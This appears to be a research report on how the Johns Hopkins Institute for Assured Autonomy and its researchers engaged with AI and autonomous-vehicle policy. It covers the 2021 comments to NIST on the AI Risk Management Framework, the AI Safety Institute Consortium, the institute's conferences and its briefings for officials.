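State safety requirements are common but fairly general. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *AV compliance is still a state by state slog for now* lists the three most common: the vehicle must be able to obey traffic and safety laws, it must be able to stop or reach another safe state if a system fails, and its manufacturer must have certified that it met federal vehicle standards when it was made. These duties are sensible, but none sets a maximum crash rate, so the usual requirements still lack the benchmark whose absence led the team to look for other sources of support.

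Progress on data is mixed. In *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a 2026 report for the District of Columbia's transportation department, Buckley, Wu and colleagues describe federal crash reporting and the additional reports California collects from companies. They also found that cities, states and operators wanted more consistent reporting. In April 2025, however, the US transportation secretary announced a new framework that included "streamlining reporting requirements", which the Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* noted with approval. Researchers will lose little if this only removes duplicate forms, but losing details of crashes would make it harder to do the evaluation that Ehsani and colleagues asked for in 2022.

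Buckley and colleagues found equity to be a recurring theme in the literature, with several works stressing that the benefits of self-driving vehicles should reach underserved communities. The IIHS table of state laws has columns for the type of operation, licensed drivers and insurance, but none for service to people who have trouble getting around. This suggests that the team's main proposal has not become a standard part of state law, though it doesn't prove that no state requires such service.

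The team's work has had little visible influence on this debate. By May 2024 the journal's website listed two articles that cited the team's law review article, and one was the team's own survey paper. The other, *Future of AI is in the states* (2023), by Mallinson and colleagues, used the patchwork of state vehicle laws to argue that state experiments will largely drive American AI policy. The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles while the states have licensed drivers. The patchwork persists partly because self-driving cars blur that division, since the vehicle also does the driving.

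The District of Columbia still allows only testing of self-driving vehicles. A bill to allow deployment stalled in a council committee in November 2026 while activists and council members debated public safety and job losses (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). The survey's statement left out job losses and mentioned the absence of a driver only as the reason rides would be cheap. People who drive a taxi or bus for a living might have answered differently if it had also mentioned their jobs.

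## How has the institute dealt with federal agencies, Congress and other policymakers?

The institute's clearest formal link with a federal agency dates from 2024, when it began leading the university's participation in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group working on standards for safe AI. The most specific advice to government from people around the institute came in 2021, when four of them sent it to NIST, apparently as individuals. The institute has also helped run conferences and seminars, but mostly for researchers.

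### What four researchers told NIST in 2021

In 2021, NIST asked the public what should go into the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told it to write. NIST wanted the guidance to be voluntary. It first set a deadline of August 19 for responses, then extended it to September 15 (NIST, 2021). Aryeh Englander used the extra time to recruit contributors through a post on a forum for effective altruists, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework request for information (RFI)* (2021). He wrote that contributions "could potentially be high-impact" because government and industry rely on NIST's standards.

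Englander also answered the request, with I-Jeng Wang, James P. Howard and Katie Zaback. The organization column is blank on their form, *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). Englander's forum profile lists APL as his employer, and he and Wang wrote the institute's draft safety report. Howard's and Zaback's employers at the time are unconfirmed. The comments are therefore the views of four people, at least two of them close to the institute, and not an institute position. Englander gave NIST a list of six organizations to consult, including the University of York's assurance program and the AI company Anthropic, but did not mention the institute.

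Englander's main complaint was that governments hardly discussed the catastrophic or even existential risks of very advanced AI. He wrote that decision makers often dismissed these risks as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments. Many experts thought such risks might arise within a few decades, and he wanted large organizations to start planning for them.

He also thought that races between companies or nations, which tempt them to cut corners on safety, were perhaps the greatest factor in AI risk. He suggested that treaties might be needed to restrain these races. He doubted voluntary promises too, because organizations often publish principles that end up "being mostly a PR piece", and he thought someone had to audit what they do.

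Wang concentrated on uncertainty, and wanted every AI model in a safety-critical use to estimate how likely its output was to be wrong. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and reports 90% confidence in each diagnosis. If about 900 are right, a doctor can use that figure to decide which patients need a second opinion. But if only 700 are right, the figure does harm, because a doctor who trusts it will skip second opinions that patients need. Wang conceded that finding good general methods for producing such estimates was still an open research problem. NIST could have recommended the estimates, but engineers could not yet have reliably met a strict requirement for them.

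Howard agreed that quantifying risk was the hardest part, because some failures are too rare to measure and others are unknown until they happen. He recommended borrowing from economists, who have long studied how to make decisions with incomplete information. He also proposed a "maturity model", a scale that grades organizations from having no risk management to having a complete response plan built into their decisions. A company could choose the level each project needs.

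For the details, Howard pointed to the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank risk, and to Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers. The comparison is useful, but his own point about missing data weakens it, because banks have long records of which loans went bad and a new kind of AI system has no such history. A maturity model also grades the organization rather than the product, so a company with excellent procedures could still release a dangerous system.

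NIST had asked about "inclusiveness". Zaback suggested that the agency refer to anti-discriminatory measures instead and treat them as requirements of a good system. For example, Zaback argued that a facial recognition system that performs poorly on Black faces has not met its requirements and is really a system for recognizing white faces.

The change matters when someone has to decide whether a product is ready. If a system correctly identified 99% of 900 white faces and 80% of 100 Black faces in a test, its overall accuracy would be 97.1%. It would meet a requirement of 95% on average but not one of 95% for each group. The change is a clear example of what the institute's leaders wanted policy to do, which was to turn a community's norm into something engineers can test, although Zaback did not present it that way.

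### How the framework compares

The table lists the main requests beside related passages in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which NIST issued in January 2023.

| Request in 2021 | Related guidance in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Englander: take catastrophic risks seriously | Where catastrophic risks are present, stop development and deployment safely until the risks are manageable |
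| Englander: restrain competitive races, perhaps by treaty | The framework is voluntary, and using it will not by itself create the right incentives |
| Wang: estimate uncertainty in safety-critical uses | Use simulation, realistic testing and live monitoring, and keep the ability to shut a system down |
| Howard: grade organizations on a maturity model | Organizations can apply the framework in varying degrees |
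| Zaback: make non-discrimination a requirement | Fairness is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which organizations have to balance |

The passage on catastrophic risks is surprisingly strong. Englander had asked for serious discussion, and NIST advised developers to stop. But the advice isn't binding, and the framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no law or industry guideline exists, each organization defines a reasonable level for itself. A company racing its competitors would therefore decide whether its own product was too dangerous, knowing that they might decide differently. NIST acknowledged the problem of incentives but had no power to negotiate treaties.

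The framework is also less strict than Zaback's proposal. An organization following it can accept somewhat less fairness in exchange for accuracy or privacy, whereas a product either meets a requirement or doesn't. However, NIST wrote that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which would count against a system that is accurate on average but performs poorly for one group.

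This overlap doesn't show that the four commenters influenced the framework. NIST's original questions already mentioned harmful bias and referred to the graded "tiers" in its cybersecurity guidance, which resemble Howard's maturity model. The agency then held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, so many other people could have made the same points.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

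NIST announced the consortium in 2023, and its work began in January 2024. It was part of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, and its members had quite different interests. The first members NIST (2024) announced included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, the safety research group Apollo Research and, provisionally, the technology institute of the labor federation AFL-CIO.

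Johns Hopkins APL announced that it had joined the consortium and that the Institute for Assured Autonomy was leading the university's involvement. Bellingham, the institute's executive director, called the consortium a chance to bring together institutes, centers and laboratories from across Johns Hopkins. Jane Pinelis, a chief AI engineer at APL, offered the laboratory's expertise in assurance and risk management and expected its contributions to help guide policy decisions. Bart Paulhamus, whose center oversees APL's share of the institute's work, thought the collaboration could shape how autonomous technologies are developed.

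These are statements of intent. The announcement promised no particular test, standard or report and gave no delivery date. No later public document appears to credit the institute with a specific contribution.

That is only weak evidence that the institute did little, since consortium members can contribute in meetings or by commenting on drafts. The university's agreement with NIST may provide better evidence. NIST currently requires each consortium member's research agreement to name everyone who takes part, even informally. The agreement would show who represented Johns Hopkins, but not whether they changed anything.

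In 2025, NIST renamed the consortium's parent body from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. CAISI would set acceptable levels of risk under the bill Gillian Hadfield endorsed.

NIST then renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium on May 29, 2026. By NIST's count, it had brought together more than 280 organizations. It will continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. NIST attributed the new direction partly to the White House's AI Action Plan. When that plan came out in July 2025, Dahbura talked to a television news service about the need for safety guardrails, according to a post by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy.

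The new name suggests a sharper break with safety than the work does. Six task groups will carry out the consortium's program:

- One will draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- A second will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- A third will look for gaps in the science of evaluating AI.
- A fourth will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on problems in language models such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.
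- A fifth will write templates for documenting data sets, models and tests.
- The last, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, covers chemical and biological security.

The group drafting test standards most closely matches the institute's work on assurance. NIST will pass the drafts to the private organizations that write technical standards, so a researcher who helped with one could affect what companies later have to show customers. That work would also be a modest start on the aircraft-style standards LaPointe hopes for.

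It is unclear whether Johns Hopkins can still help. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and there is no public confirmation that the university signed.

### The drone industry and the assured autonomy conferences

The institute's first outside partner for policy work was the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), an industry group that represents companies and professionals in defense and civilian markets from more than 60 countries. In October 2020, Johns Hopkins APL reported that LaPointe, Dahbura and their colleagues were working with AUVSI on the safety, security, operations, ethics and policy of AI systems.

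LaPointe gave a keynote at the association's online annual conference that month. Other keynote speakers included a senior Air Force acquisition official, the deputy administrator of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the head of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. The institute therefore had access to both buyers and sellers of autonomous systems. But APL described the partnership only in general terms, and no joint standard or policy paper appears to have come from it.

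A partnership like this is useful because manufacturers know how their machines fail, and a safety method they refuse to adopt won't protect anyone. But they also have a financial interest in rules that let them sell soon. Without a published product, it is impossible to tell whether the institute pushed AUVSI's members toward stricter testing or mainly gave them a respected speaker.

The institute's conference series began in 2019 as an internal Johns Hopkins event. In 2022 the institute opened it to participants worldwide, working with APL and IEEE, the largest professional organization for engineers. APL announced that the first IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy would be held online on March 22 and 23 of that year. LaPointe said that people working on different parts of the problem "tend to be siloed off from one another", and she wanted to use the conference to find the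 gaps between them.

Its chair, the APL cybersecurity researcher Lanier Watkins, described autonomy as a scale. At level one a person has to intervene directly, and at level four the machine creates and approves its own rules. Watkins worried that everyone wanted to reach level four right away, before anyone knew how to make sure such a machine was working on its user's behalf.

| Edition | Place | Evidence of policy content |
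|---|---|---|
| March 22–23, 2022 | Online | Organizers hoped to bring together engineers, ethicists and policymakers |
| June 6–8, 2023 | APL, Maryland | One of 12 suggested topics was standards, ethics and policies |
| October 10–11, 2024 | Vanderbilt University, Nashville | One of 26 suggested topics was standards, ethics and policies |

The later conferences were mainly technical. In 2023 the organizers of the series, which they call ICAA, asked for papers on detecting, responding to and recovering from failures of safety, security and privacy. The proceedings from IEEE (2023) open with papers on repairing systems that learn and on spotting unusual network traffic. For 2024 the organizers added certification, the evaluation of large general-purpose models and lessons from industry to the list of topics. Certification bears on regulation, but a paper about it may still deal only with engineering.

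The institute's role also becomes less clear. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *2023 IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA)* lists APL as a supporter, but not the institute. It also lists an IEEE society whose support the organizers had applied for. An APL researcher chaired the 2024 conference, with a program chair from Vanderbilt. Since APL co-runs the institute, this may only be a difference in labeling.

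The tangible result was a body of research papers. The 2024 volume runs to 124 pages, according to IEEE's *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA 2024)* (2025). Regulators may have attended or read the papers, but there are no public attendance lists. The 2024 conference appears to be the latest in the series.

### Events with officials and congressional staff

*The Future of Humans and Machines*, the undated program for a one-day forum on assuring AI, has the strongest list of government speakers, though the forum may never have taken place. The program lists LaPointe alongside Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. It also lists Dean Souleles, chief technology advisor at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Elham Tabassi of NIST, who in 2021 was one of the officials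 promoting the planned risk framework. One panel was to debate whether to "Go Fast or Go Slow?" with AI.

Judging by the speakers' job titles, the forum was probably scheduled for 2019 or 2020. The contact person was at APL, and the program does not present the institute as host. If the forum took place, LaPointe met several of the officials who would soon write federal policy on AI.

Two 2024 events in Washington are harder to connect with the institute. On June 5, the university hosted a Forum on Engineered AI Systems, which included a session on policy, governance and ethics among its six sessions. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF spoke in that session. ITIF's notice, *Policy, Governance, and Ethical Considerations In AI* (2024), lists the hosts as the Whiting School of Engineering and a forum of the National Academy of Engineering. The Whiting School co-runs the institute, but that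 alone doesn't make this an institute event.

On July 19 Johns Hopkins experts met with about 50 congressional staff members to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes the session as part of a trend, with similar ones run by Princeton and Stanford. Such briefings can matter more than a conference because staff members draft the bills. It is not clear whether any of the experts came from the institute.

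The institute's own recent events have been for academics. It belongs to a group of universities that want ethics to be "at the forefront of the conversation in AI", as a member of the group's Texas team put it in UT Austin's *UT, Universities Join Forces on AI Ethics*. In early 2025 the institute and the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics hosted the group in Washington to discuss how universities can guide the development of AI. The two institutes also ran a seminar series that spring. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, spoke in February on what privacy law can teach people who write AI regulation, and Tom Zick of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center spoke in March on benchmarks for responsible AI. Officials could have listened to the seminars on Zoom.

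In September 2025, after the Coast Guard reported on its investigation into the loss of the Titan submersible with five people aboard, Bellingham discussed how oversight and engineering standards could have averted the disaster. The institute quoted him: "If something catastrophic happens, it should be because it wasn't preventable." The Titan carried a crew and was not an autonomous system, but his comment is one of the plainest endorsements of outside oversight by any of the institute's leaders.

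No testimony to Congress by those leaders has been found. APL's announcements and the institute's 2025 posts don't mention any, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Witness lists and written statements are spread across many committees, and an institute member could have testified under the name of APL or the university.

Whether the institute has filed formal comments with agencies is an open question for the same reason. Any comments would most likely be in the dockets, or public files, of the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The institute promised recommendations on safety standards from its drone project and a policy framework from its vehicle project, so those two agencies would have been the natural recipients. The White House science office and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, have also asked for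 public comments on AI. A filing in any of these dockets could show that the institute took a position on a specific rule, which its conferences and consortium membership do not show.
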